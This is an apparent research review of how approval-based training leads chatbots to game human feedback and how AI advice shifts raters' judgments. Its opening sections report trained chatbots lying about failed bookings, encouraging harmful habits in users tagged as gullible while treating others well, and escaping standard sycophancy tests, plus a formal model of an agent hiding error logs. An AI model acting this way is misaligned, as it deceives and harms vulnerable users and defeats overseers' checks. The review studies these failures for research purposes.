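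In the therapy-style and political chats, the user's approval comes from a fixed preference. According to the rating model's instructions for conversations about overspending, a susceptible user wants the chatbot to "affirm their decision to overspend". This user need not be mistaken about any fact, so more information might not change the rating. But the preference existed before the chatbot wrote anything, so the chatbot did not create it.

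The advice setting comes closest to rater change. After the chatbot's first reply, the simulation estimates how likely the user is to go through with the harmful act, then randomly determines whether they do. If they do, they report back that it went well, and the rating model is instructed that this user rates replies according to how they feel. An early reply that leads the user to act can therefore raise the rating of a later reply.

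Even so, Williams and colleagues call all four behaviours "feedback gaming", meaning that the chatbot exploits a flaw in how users rate. They reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting effects, such as changed values, though they grant that the mathematics could describe their settings as either. The advice setting shows a change within a conversation but does not test whether the user would judge an unrelated item differently.

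Before training, the chatbot's behaviour was almost entirely acceptable, except in some of the advice cases. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings and became more extreme as training went on. The same pattern appeared in three Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

### Singling out susceptible users

Every user in these first experiments rewarded the bad behaviour. That is implausible for therapy-style chats, where many people would prefer an honest answer, so the researchers divided the therapy users into two groups. Susceptible users gave high ratings to replies that encouraged their harmful habits, and the others gave high ratings to replies that discouraged them. The chatbot could read notes that described susceptible users as gullible or dependent on its advice and the others as independent.

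Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while treating everyone else appropriately. In one pair of test conversations, a restaurant worker describes his outbursts of anger in identical words. The chatbot offers to help him find the causes when notes describe him as independent, but tells him that his staff and family are to blame when the notes describe him as gullible.

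This would barely change an average over all users. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and the share of harmful replies they approve rises from 10% to 90% while nothing changes for anyone else. The overall rate would rise by 1.6 percentage points, well within the margin of error of a test with 250 verdicts. A panel of 35 raters drawn from the same population, the number Wen and colleagues used for their reading task, would have about an even chance of including no susceptible people. Someone who read 100 randomly chosen conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user.

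Even a panel with several susceptible raters could miss the problem if the chatbot could not recognise them. Paid raters usually judge outputs written without any information about them, so a model can exploit only weaknesses that are common among raters. Raters who talk with the model, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did, reveal more about themselves.

How well a model can target a small group depends on how clearly its members stand out. Let p be the chance that a user is susceptible, given everything the chatbot can see. Encouraging the harmful habit raises the expected rating if

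p × (gain with a susceptible user) > (1 − p) × (loss with any other user)

If the gain and the loss are equal, p must exceed 50%. When 2% of users are susceptible, a cue must therefore be more than 49 times as common among them as among other users. The notes in the main experiment were about as clear as a cue can be.

Follow-up experiments tested other cues on simulated users, half of whom were susceptible. In one, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for susceptible users and blue for the rest. The chatbot learned to exploit this difference faster than it had with the word "gullible", and the researchers suspect that "gullible" made the safety-trained model more careful at first. In another, both groups opened with identical messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by how they responded. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible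 users and 20% of conversations with other users. The chatbot can therefore target users with weak cues, but less accurately, and these experiments do not show that it could do so if only 2% of users were susceptible.

### What standard tests detected

The researchers also gave the trained models three public tests. The first measures how far a model's accuracy on quiz questions shifts when the user states an opinion about the answer. The second measures how its feedback on a poem, argument or mathematical solution changes when the user claims to like it, dislike it or have written it. The third gives the model unfinished sentences and counts how often at least one of 25 completions is toxic. Williams and colleagues report these scores, where higher is worse:

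| Model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, all users susceptible | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% susceptible | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, with safety data added | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

The tests detected some of the misbehavior. The political model and the therapy model trained only on susceptible users both became noticeably more sycophantic on quiz questions. But the booking model, which had learned to invent reservations, scored exactly as it had before training, and the advice model scored better than before on all three tests. The therapy model that targeted 2% of users also looked slightly better than the original. A quiz question contains neither a failed booking nor notes about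 a gullible user, so it doesn't recreate the conditions in which these models misbehave.

Among the therapy models, the one trained with added safety data scored best on all three tests, but the extra data did little to reduce its harmful behaviour in therapy chats. A developer relying on the tests would have concluded that the problem was solved.

Filtering the training data worked better, but it could make the problem harder to see. When GPT-4o-mini removed conversations it judged harmful before each round of training, the booking chatbot stopped lying about reservations and instead learned to steer people away from booking. For instance, it told someone worried about subtitles that a film festival might be tiring. The researchers had warned GPT-4o-mini that users could not see the errors.

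### When the rater cannot see what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a formal account of the blind spot in the booking setting. In their model, the AI sees everything that happens and the rater sees only part of it, such as a log file. The rater forms a belief about what probably happened and rates according to that belief. Let G be the true value of what happened, by the rater's own standards, and let G_obs be the average value of the possibilities the rater has in mind, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is. The overestimation error is

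E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)

Their main example is an agent that installs a graphics driver and then tries to install a second program, CUDA. The second installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 11 to the user, and a failure that appears in the log is worth −4. The agent can also suppress error messages, and a hidden failure is worth −5 because the user dislikes having errors hidden. Stopping after the driver is worth 1.

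After a hidden failure, the log shows only that the driver was installed, so the user cannot tell whether the agent stopped there or hid a failure. If the user thinks both are equally likely, they will value the log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2, which is 3 points higher than its true value and 2 points higher than an honest error message.

| What the agent does | True average value | Average value as the user sees it | Average overestimation |
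|---|---|---|---|
| Tries CUDA and logs errors | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3 | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Stops after the driver | 1 | −2 | 0 |

Training on this user's ratings favours hiding errors, although logging them serves the user better. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. An agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error and its apparent value are both higher than those of a reference policy. Here the reference is the truly best policy, which logs errors.

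The result depends on how suspicious the user is. If the user thought there was more than a five-in-six chance that a silent log concealed a failure, the silent log would look worse than an honest error message, and training would favour honesty. But if the user is too suspicious, the agent may waste effort proving that it did the work, which the researchers call overjustification. They prove that, if the same events always produce the same log and the truly best policy does not get the best ratings, any policy that does get the best ratings must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

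This model fits an omitted error better than an outright lie. In it, what the rater sees depends on events in the world, which leaves out cases where the AI tells the rater what happened, as the booking chatbot does. The rater is also "stateless", so the same log always leads to the same belief and rating, no matter how many times the rater has been fooled before.

### When the rater's values can move

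Carroll and colleagues make the rater's state of mind part of what the AI can affect. It includes anything that influences a judgment, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the same action can receive a different score from each state of mind. Their framework has several possible totals for one sequence of events:

- **Initial reward** scores every step by the person's standards at the beginning.
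- **Real-time reward** scores each step by the standards the person has at that moment.
- **Final reward** scores every step by the standards the person ends up with.

The difference from hidden information is easiest to see when both accounts describe the same behaviour. In one example from the advice setting, a transplant patient asks whether to skip a dose of the medicine that protects the new organ. The chatbot encourages it, and the patient enjoys the break. Suppose the patient skips two doses and taking both would have been worth 0. The numbers below are invented.

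In the first version, the patient cares about protecting the organ throughout but wrongly believes that no harm has been done. Each skipped dose seems worth +4 but is really worth −8. In the second version, the patient knows the risk throughout. They value skipping the first dose at −8, but the experience changes their priorities, and they value skipping each later dose at +4.

| | Fooled patient (Lang and colleagues) | Changed patient (Carroll and colleagues) |
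|---|---|---|
| By the original standards | −16, the true value | −16, initial reward |
| As each dose is skipped | Not a separate score | −8 + 4 = −4, real-time reward |
| By the patient's view at the end | +8, the apparent value | +8, final reward |
| Overestimation error | 24 | 0 |

Both patients give the chatbot a thumbs-up at the end. In the first version that rating is wrong, and the chatbot's advice counts as deceptive inflation relative to telling the patient to take the medicine. In the second version the patient has overlooked nothing, so there is no overestimation. Whether the chatbot did well depends on whether the patient's earlier or later standards should count, which cannot be settled mathematically. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing and find that each either risks encouraging unwanted influence or makes the system impractically cautious. They regard standard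 RLHF as similar to final reward, because people judge outputs after seeing them.

To tell the two versions apart, researchers could show the patient a blood test showing damage to the organ and ask for the rating again. The fooled patient should withdraw their approval, but the changed patient had accepted the risk and may not. This would separate missing information from changed values, but it would not detect every kind of rater change. If the chatbot had convinced a patient that missed doses are generally harmless, that patient would also withdraw their approval after seeing the blood test, but might already have applied the belief to other judgments. To detect this, researchers would need to give the patient anchor items about other medicines before and after the conversation.

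Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with how the person's standards would have developed if the AI had done nothing. Such a test would therefore also need unexposed patients, because they might come to resent the side effects too.

### What the simulated users leave out

Williams and colleagues did not measure what their simulated users believed, although a rating of 9 for a false booking confirmation implies that the user thinks the booking succeeded. The users also did not rate anything unrelated to the conversation, so the researchers would not have noticed a shift in the users' general standards.

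The rater's beliefs could not have shifted lastingly, because the rating model's weights stayed frozen and the chatbot never met the same opening situation twice. The notes labelled "AI Memory" record what the chatbot knows about the user and give the user no memory of earlier conversations. The instructions for longer therapy chats describe the person as a new user of the app. Any gain in approval between rounds must therefore have come from changes in the chatbot's behaviour, much as with the frozen graders that Gao and colleagues used.

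The researchers tried conversations of up to ten steps, which would give a chatbot more time to influence someone. Harmful behaviour did not increase significantly compared with conversations of one or two steps, but training was unstable, and they concluded that their method was too weak for conversations of that length. The result is therefore weak evidence about what would happen with better training.

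The situations also favoured the behaviours the researchers were looking for. The booking tool always failed and harmful acts always turned out to be enjoyable, which the researchers acknowledge is unrealistic. The rule for assigning thumbs may matter too. If a developer pooled all conversations and kept the top sixteenth, a group of 2% of users who gave the highest ratings could supply almost a third of the positive examples. With real users, the group's influence would depend on how often its members press the button. The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn through training to find and exploit such users, but it does not estimate how often this happens.

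### Evidence from real users

Feedback from real users shows some of the same tendencies. Han and colleagues found that users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on only about 0.1% of its messages. The reward model they trained on those hearts sometimes scored justified refusals lower, because people seldom react warmly to a refusal. This resembles the fixed preference in the therapy setting, although users who dislike a refusal are not necessarily vulnerable.

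The reward model, a frozen model of users' past reactions, scored ten versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts. The versions' average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts in live tests. The model should have predicted hearts less well if they had depended mainly on how each new version changed its users. This suggests that users' habits were stable, but a drift affecting all versions equally would leave the correlation unchanged.

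*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a study of chatbots in public use, describes an effect closer to the advice setting. It found that models trained to predict thumbs-up ratings gave too much weight to how satisfied the user already seemed before the latest reply. They also favoured long answers over clarifying questions and rewarded the pleasantries that end a conversation. After a failed experiment, the team stopped optimising the chatbot directly for these predictions and used them only as extra scores when ranking candidate replies. OpenAI reported a related problem in 2025, naming a reward based partly on thumbs ratings as one cause of an overly flattering GPT-4o update (*Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, 2026).

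The most direct evidence on harmful conversations comes from *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines thumbs ratings from users of Anthropic's Claude. It compares ratings of all conversations with ratings of those that carried a moderate or severe risk of disempowering the user, for instance by distorting their beliefs or decisions. Users tended to rate the risky conversations favourably, at least in the short term. But each rating covered a whole conversation, and it is unknown how the same users would have rated a safer reply. Some may have wanted agreement from the start, while others may have been persuaded during the conversation.

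## People's own judgments before and after working with a biased AI

To tell whether a person already agreed with a chatbot or was persuaded by it, researchers need a record of what the person thought beforehand. Glickman and Sharot (2024) collected such records in experiments with 1,401 participants, reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. In the first experiment, people with a slight bias labelled images, and a neural network trained on their labels exaggerated the bias. Other people then worked with the network and became more biased. The experiment therefore showed both a network learning its labellers' fixed blind spot and people's own judgments changing after they worked with that network.

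### How the network exaggerated a small bias

Fifty people each saw 100 arrays of 12 faces, for half a second per array, and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. The faces were blends of sad and happy expressions, so the researchers could calculate the right answer. Exactly half of the arrays were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time, which is a small bias. Their answers also contained a lot of noise, since only 63% of them were right.

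The researchers trained a network on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new arrays. It answered "more sad" for 65% of them. To find out why, they trained the same kind of network on three other sets of labels. The table gives each bias as the percentage of "more sad" answers minus 50.

| Training labels | Labels correct | Bias in labels | Network correct | Bias in network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
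| True answers | 100% | 0 | 96% | 1 |
| True answers, 3% switched | 97% | 3 | 94% | 3 |
| People's answers | 63% | 3 | 66% | 15 |
| Random answers with a slight bias | 50% | 3 | 50% | 50 |

The same three-point bias grew more when the labels were noisier. The network gives whichever answer is more likely for an array, so if people would call an array "more sad" 55% of the time, the network calls it "more sad" every time. With random labels, every array is slightly more likely to be labelled "more sad". A network that always answers "more sad" matches 53% of those labels, while one that gives that answer at random 53% of the time matches only 0.53² + 0.47² = 50.2%. With almost perfect labels, few arrays are uncertain enough for a slight bias to decide the answer. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) proves for an idealised case that even the best possible classifier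 overuses the more common label when the data contain little information about which label is right.

A rough calculation shows how much of the increase this explains. Suppose the sadness of the arrays follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. People answer "more sad" when an array's sadness, plus a constant bias b, plus random noise with standard deviation σ, is above zero. Then

people's share of "more sad" answers = Φ(b / √(1 + σ²))

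ideal network's share = Φ(b)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. An accuracy of 63% implies that σ is about 2.3, and a 53% share of "more sad" answers then implies that b is about 0.19. An ideal network would therefore answer "more sad" 57–58% of the time, so the remaining seven or eight points need another explanation. Leino and colleagues found that the usual training method can rely too heavily on weak clues when data are limited, which may have added to the bias here.

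The biased network agreed with people's labels 69% of the time and with the truth 66% of the time. A network that was always right would have agreed with the labels only 63% of the time, because that is how often the people were right. The biased network would therefore have scored higher than a perfect one if quality had been measured by agreement with these people, although a six-point difference is close to the margin of error for 300 arrays.

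The bias was also partly due to inexperience. People answered "more sad" 57% of the time in their first block of trials and 52% after that, so training on all their answers preserved a mistake they were already correcting.

### Recording the answer before the advice

Another 50 people judged 150 arrays on their own and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. They then judged 300 more in six blocks. For each array they gave their own answer, saw the network's answer for two seconds, and could then change theirs. When the network disagreed with them, they switched 33% of the time. In a separate test with no adviser, people changed 4% of their answers.

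Switching would increase the share of "more sad" answers even if nobody's judgment had changed. If people start at 50% and are equally willing to switch in either direction, the increase is

switching rate × (network's share − people's share) = 0.33 × (65 − 50) ≈ 5 points

A study that recorded only final answers could therefore find a bias in people whose unaided judgment had not worsened. Glickman and Sharot avoided this by analysing the first answers, which people gave before seeing the network's answer to that array. Any effect of the network on these answers had to come from earlier arrays. The share of "more sad" first answers rose from 50.7% in the first block to 61.4% in the last, with an average of 56.3%.

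These figures don't show what people had learned. People may have come to see the faces as sadder, or they may have guessed "more sad" when unsure because it seemed to be the more common answer. Either habit would carry over to new arrays, so either would be a change in how they judged. But people may also have tried to anticipate the network's answer to avoid being contradicted, and they would have no reason to do that once the network was gone.

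### Human partners and swapped labels

Another group saw answers from human partners who had studied the first group's answers, much as the network had. These partners did not exaggerate the bias and answered "more sad" 55% of the time. For two further groups, the researchers swapped the descriptions, so one group believed the network was a person and the other believed the human partners were an AI.

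| Source of the answers | What people were told | Switched after disagreement | Average rise in own "more sad" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | An AI | 33% | 6.4 points |
| Network | A person | 17% | 3.9 points |
| People | An AI | 32% | 2.5 points |
| People | A person | 11% | 0.9 points (not significant) |

All four groups judged the same number of arrays, so practice or tiredness alone cannot explain the differences. The human partners' answers were less biased than the AI's and gave people less to learn, so comparing the first and last rows does not show that people learn more readily from an AI than from a person.

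The groups with swapped descriptions show that how often raters give way to a model is a poor measure of how much it has changed their own judgments. People who thought the human answers came from an AI switched about as often as those who worked with the real network, but their own judgments moved less than half as far. People who thought the network was a person switched only half as often, yet their judgments moved at least as far as those of the people who thought the human answers came from an AI.

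### Accurate advice and a before-and-after test

Working with an AI can also make people's own judgments more accurate. In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots went from left to right, and worked in turn with three simple programs. One was always right, one gave answers averaging 25 points too high, and one made random errors of about the same size. They again gave their own estimates first.

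With the biased program, people's own estimates went from 0.6 to 2.7 points too high. With the accurate program, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. The program with random errors produced no significant bias, so people had learned the direction of the biased program's errors. In follow-up groups that used a single program for five blocks, the biased program increased bias by 5 points and the accurate one reduced error by 3.6 points.

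Participants thought the accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one, but both had the same measured influence. Asking raters whether a model has changed their judgment is therefore unlikely to reveal a bias they have picked up from it.

In a third experiment, a hundred people looked at photographs of six people of different races and genders and chose the one most likely to be a financial manager. Half of the participants then viewed pictures of financial managers made by Stable Diffusion, an image generator, which showed white men 85% of the time. The other half, the control group, viewed abstract patterns. When the participants repeated the task, the first group's choices of white men rose from 32% to 38%, while the control group's went from 28% to 27%.

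The generated pictures were no longer on screen in the second round of choices, so people were not simply anticipating the AI's next answer. But they had just seen a hundred sets of pictures labelled as financial managers, and some may have guessed what the researchers expected. The question also has no gold label, so the experiment is clearer evidence of a shift towards the AI's pattern than of a loss of accuracy.

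### After the AI is switched off

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) tested whether people keep making an AI's errors when they no longer have its advice. Participants diagnosed a fictional disease by judging whether images of tissue samples had more dark or light cells. A simulated AI gave the right answer for 50 of 60 samples but was always wrong about the ten with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. Participants then judged more samples without it.

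In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) repeated the test with a control group that never received the AI's advice. This time the AI was always wrong about samples with 60% dark cells. The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of sample the AI got wrong.

| Experiment | With the AI | After the AI was switched off | People with no AI experience |
|---|---|---|---|
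| 2023, 199 people | 35% | 18% | 5% |
| 2023, 197 people | 37% | 33% | 7% |
| 2026, 243 people, figures for those not warned | 35% | 24% | 6% |

These people may have become careless while the AI was helping and needed time to start concentrating again. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) gives some reason to suspect this. In its arithmetic and reading experiments with 1,222 people, those who lost access to an AI after 10–15 minutes did worse and gave up more often than those who had never used it.

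However, carelessness should cause errors in both directions, and participants had evidently learned the AI's particular mistake. In the 2023 experiments, people who no longer had the AI's help misclassified 18–33% of samples with 40% dark cells but 1–2% of those with 60%, although the majority was equally narrow in both. When the AI's error changed in 2026, participants' errors changed too. They misclassified 24% of samples with 60% dark cells and 6% of those with 40%.

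People also carried the AI's bias over to samples it had never labelled, which is strong evidence that working with it changed raters' judgments. After the AI was switched off, people saw some samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which have no right answer. In the two 2023 experiments, those who had worked with the AI classified 58% and 74% of these samples in the direction of its bias, compared with 43% and 53% for people who had not yet used it.

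Noticing the AI's mistakes did not reliably protect people. In the 2023 experiments, 58% and 81% of participants said they had detected errors in its advice. An explicit warning helped somewhat. In the 2026 experiment, people who had been told that AI systems can be biased made nearly as many errors as people who had not been warned while both had the AI's advice. After the AI was switched off, the warned group misclassified 15% of the critical samples, not significantly different from the control group.

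An AI can also change how sure people are of their answers. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in their own decisions moved towards the confidence an AI displayed, and that this could continue after the AI was removed. Most users' confidence became a worse guide to whether they were right. A study that records only whether raters accept an output would miss this change.

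The learned errors persisted after the advice stopped, but nobody checked whether they were still there the next day. Vicente and Matute tested people in the same session, the 2026 online sessions took about 15 minutes in total, and Glickman and Sharot did not test how long the effects they found lasted.

### Writing with a biased assistant

Raters often judge text on questions where people disagree, whereas the tasks with tissue samples and faces had right answers. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues at Cornell University used a biased autocomplete tool to study such questions (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). In their first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised tests in education. One group wrote unaided. Another saw suggestions from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour the tests,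 and could accept them by pressing a key. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing without suggestions.

In a survey afterwards, people who had used the tool were almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than those who had written unaided. The tool also had a stronger effect than the list of arguments, so the information in the arguments does not seem to explain the whole shift. But the group with the list read it once, before they started writing, while the tool's suggestions kept appearing as people were putting their views into words. The difference could come from more frequent or better-timed exposure as well as from writing with an AI.

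The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of users who accepted no suggestions. This suggests that seeing the suggestions was enough to cause it, though these users were not a random sample and may have differed from the rest in other ways.

In an earlier experiment with 1,506 writers, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) found a similar shift in opinions about social media. Both experiments measured attitudes only after the writing, so the researchers could not tell who had changed their mind and who had held that view from the start. They could still estimate the average effect because they had assigned people to groups at random.

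In a second experiment, Williams-Ceci measured people's starting positions by asking 1,097 participants for their opinions weeks before they wrote about one of four topics, such as the death penalty or fracking. The delay made it harder for them to remember their earlier answers and repeat them for consistency. Those who used the biased tool moved from their starting positions towards the AI's, while the control group did not. Neither warning people about the bias beforehand nor explaining it afterwards reduced the shift. Most users did not notice the bias, and about three-quarters called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

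### How closely this resembles approval training

None of these experiments trained an AI on its participants' approval. Glickman and Sharot's network learned to predict labels and did not change while people worked with it, and the researchers wrote the dot programs by hand. The face and dot experiments therefore show that an AI can change people's judgments without being rewarded for it. The autocomplete tools are less clear, because they ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained partly on human ratings, but Williams-Ceci and colleagues chose the direction of the bias. None of the experiments shows whether training on approval would make such changes larger or more common.

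The researchers describe their result as a feedback loop, but they did not train another network on the answers of the people who had become more biased. By the rough calculation above, an ideal network trained on answers that were 61% "more sad", with the same amount of noise, would answer "more sad" about 77% of the time. This could happen if a developer kept collecting labels from people who had already worked with the model. The estimate assumes that people's bias stays at its level in the last block, which nobody has tested.

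Participants judged faces or dots and did not rate the AI's work. Someone who has come to see more faces as sad would probably accept more of the network's wrong "more sad" answers, but the researchers did not test this. The face task was also difficult, and people tend to rely more on advice when they are unsure. The tissue experiments suggest that people can learn an AI's bias even when the task is not difficult, because people without the AI made few errors and those who worked with it still learned its mistake.

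Learning from the network may have been reasonable. Participants couldn't check the right answers, and the network's accuracy of 66% was slightly better than the first group's 63%. If an adviser at least as accurate as you answers "more sad" two-thirds of the time, you have some reason to think that sad arrays are more common. Glickman and Sharot similarly note that people could become more biased while updating their beliefs rationally. The people in the tissue experiments are harder to defend, because they had a clear rule and could see that the AI's advice broke it.

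A reasonable change in raters' judgments can be just as damaging for a developer as a foolish one, and more practice with the same model would probably strengthen it. Feedback on the right answers would give raters a reason to stop trusting the model where it is wrong, but this feedback requires gold labels, which developers often lack for the outputs they need people to judge.

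## Fresh raters, repeated raters and re-scored items

The experiments with faces and tissue samples showed that an AI can change people's judgments, but they used tasks built for that purpose. A developer can check whether its own raters have changed in two standard ways. It can give the same outputs to fresh and exposed raters and compare their verdicts, or slip old items back into the same raters' work and see whether their verdicts have changed.

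### What each design can detect

Even when fresh and exposed raters judge identical outputs, a difference in their verdicts may not come from exposure. If the exposed group is made up of raters who are still with the company after six months, they may have been more lenient from the start. Researchers can avoid this problem by recruiting everyone at once, randomly choosing who will work with the trained model, and giving the others equally long work on something else. In one of their tissue-sample experiments, Vicente and Matute randomly assigned 100 people to work with the AI and 99 to work without it.

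Fresh raters do not stay fresh for long. The people who worked with Glickman and Sharot's network became more biased within a single session, so a fresh group should judge any unrelated items first, and then only a few of the trained model's outputs.

Researchers can use anchor items to compare each rater's later judgments with their earlier ones, so lasting differences between people cancel out. But a rater who remembers an old verdict may repeat it even though their standards have changed. Researchers can avoid this by preparing two matched sets of anchor items. Half the raters judge set A first and set B later, and the other half do the reverse. Nobody sees an item twice, and any difference in difficulty between the sets averages out.

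Practice, new instructions or fatigue could also shift raters' verdicts on anchor items. A study therefore needs to combine the two designs by having unexposed raters judge the same anchors on the same days.

### Re-scoring old exam answers

Educational testing has used anchor items for decades. The Trends in International Mathematics and Science Study (TIMSS) tests pupils in many countries every four years and repeats some questions to measure progress. If scorers become more lenient between rounds, pupils appear to improve when they have not, just as a model's approval can rise without its answers getting better.

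*Automated and Human Scoring in TIMSS* (Bookbinder, Tyack and colleagues, 2024) describes how the organisers check for this. For each of a set of repeated questions, they keep 200 pupils' answers from the previous round and mix them into the current scoring. Everyone who scores those blocks of questions must take part, and the scoring guides stay the same. Two people also independently score 200 answers to each question from the current round, which shows how often scorers disagree when no time has passed.

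*Reviewing the TIMSS Achievement Data* (Tyack, Fishbein and colleagues, 2025) reports these averages across countries for the 2023 round. Each range covers two subjects and two grades.

| Comparison | Exact agreement |
|---|---|
| Two scorers in the same country, 2023 | 94–97% |
| 2019 scores against 2023 scores for the same answers | 88–96% |
| Scorers in different countries, 2023 | 83–94% |

Agreement was somewhat lower across four years than within one round, which is what a little drift would produce. But the same-country figures cover every question that people scored, while the comparison over time covers only nine or ten per grade, and those may have been harder to score.

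An agreement rate also doesn't show whether the new scores were higher or lower. Suppose 2023 scorers agree with 92% of the old scores on questions worth one point. The average score rises by eight percentage points if the new scorers were more generous in every disagreement, but stays the same if the disagreements split evenly. A developer should therefore report how many verdicts changed each way. TIMSS also compares one team of scorers with another, and many of the individuals may be different, so it can detect a change in the scoring but not in a particular person.

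Choosing anchors by their old scores can also make a rater's standards appear to change when they haven't. A rater with constant standards might still reverse 10% of verdicts at random on a second reading. If a developer re-tests 80 outputs the rater accepted and 20 the rater rejected, about eight acceptances will become rejections and about two rejections will become acceptances. The rater now accepts about 74 and looks stricter. With 20 acceptances and 80 rejections, the same rater would accept about 26 and look more lenient.

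Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, give an example in which the standard analysis finds no drift, more leniency or more severity depending only on which old answers the testers selected for re-scoring. They recommend taking the answers that received a given score and comparing their new scores with their second scores from the original round, so that only a change larger than the original disagreement counts as drift. With gold labels, it is simpler to select answers by whether they are correct, regardless of how the raters first judged them.

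Drift in testing programmes is often small on average. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that essay scoring became slightly more severe on some traits and moderately more lenient on others, with a cumulative effect of less than one point on scales spanning hundreds of points. Individual raters can vary much more. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) followed a large group of raters of a national English examination from 2002 to 2014 and found that individual characteristics such as severity were not stable from one sitting to the next. None of these scorers was rating a model that had learned to please them, so some change in a rater's standards is to be expected even without such a model.

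### More lenient or less discerning?

When two groups of scorers give the same answers different scores, a testing programme can adjust later scores by the average difference. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* explains that this adjustment is meant only to make the groups comparable, so it typically does not matter which group scored more accurately. But a developer needs to know whether exposed raters have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

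Signal detection theory separates this ability from general leniency. It assumes that each output gives the rater an impression of how correct it is. Impressions of correct outputs follow one bell curve, and impressions of wrong outputs follow another, lower one. The rater accepts everything above some cutoff. Two measures describe such a rater:

d′ = z(hits) − z(false positives)

c = −0.5 × [z(hits) + z(false positives)]

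Hits are the share of correct outputs that the rater accepts. The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Discernment, d′, is the distance between the two curves. The rater's cutoff, c, is measured from the midpoint between the curves, and a negative value means the rater is lenient.

The figures below are invented. They show a set of anchor items before a period of work with the model, and two possible results afterwards.

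| | Hits | False positives | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| After, more lenient | 88% | 42% | 1.38 | −0.49 |
| After, with a false belief | 60% | 50% | 0.25 | −0.13 |

In the second row, the false positive rate has risen by 12 points, but the raters also accept more correct answers. Their discernment is practically unchanged, and only their cutoff for accepting an answer has moved. A researcher who recorded only the false positive rate would wrongly conclude that the raters had become easier to fool.

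Leniency still lowers these raters' accuracy, from 75% to 73% if half the outputs are correct. The drop is larger if only a quarter are correct, from 72.5% to 65.5%, because there are more errors for a lenient rater to let through. Stricter instructions might restore the old cutoff.

The third row shows anchor items that concern a false belief, such as the rule about spoken promises and leases. Raters who have learned this belief accept some wrong answers and reject some right ones. Their leniency hardly changes, but they have lost most of their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones on these items, so stricter instructions would not help them.

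This kind of change is easy to miss when few anchors cover the affected subject. If only one anchor in ten concerned leases, hits on the whole set would fall to 78% and false positives would rise to 32%, leaving d′ at 1.24. An anchor set should therefore include subjects the model has discussed with raters, and researchers should analyse those subjects separately.

One rater also provides too little data to detect even the large shift in leniency above. With 50 correct and 50 wrong anchors on each occasion, the change in c of −0.33 has a margin of error of about 0.39. Pooling ten such raters reduces the margin to about 0.12, if their verdicts are independent.

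The formulas assume that raters' impressions of correct outputs vary as much as their impressions of wrong ones. If they don't, a change in the cutoff alone can change d′. Researchers can check the assumption by asking raters how sure they are, which reveals several cutoffs instead of one. This works only if the payment scheme doesn't distort the answers, as it did for the raters hired by Wen and colleagues.

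### How often raters contradict themselves

Evidence that raters changed has to exceed their ordinary inconsistency. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, measured this inconsistency in two datasets that use 100-point scales, PRISM (ratings of chatbot replies) and PluriHarms (ratings of how harmful prompts are). They counted one person's ratings of two identical or very similar items as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. This happened in 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms.

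Some of the PluriHarms pairs differed in meaning, which could justify different ratings. The clearest results come from three pairs that the researchers judged equivalent. In those pairs, 71% of ratings differed by 15 points or less, but 17% differed by more than 30. One person gave the maximum harm rating to a request for steps to override a reactor's safety controls and zero to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

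PRISM also contains exact repeats. One person rated the same exchange, a "Hello" answered with a standard greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 repeats whose scores differed by at least 15 points. They attributed 57% to people having no real preference about the content and 32% to people forming a view on the spot, for example about whether a neutral reply on a celebrity was balanced or evasive. These percentages depend on the researchers' reading of each case and cover only inconsistent repeats.

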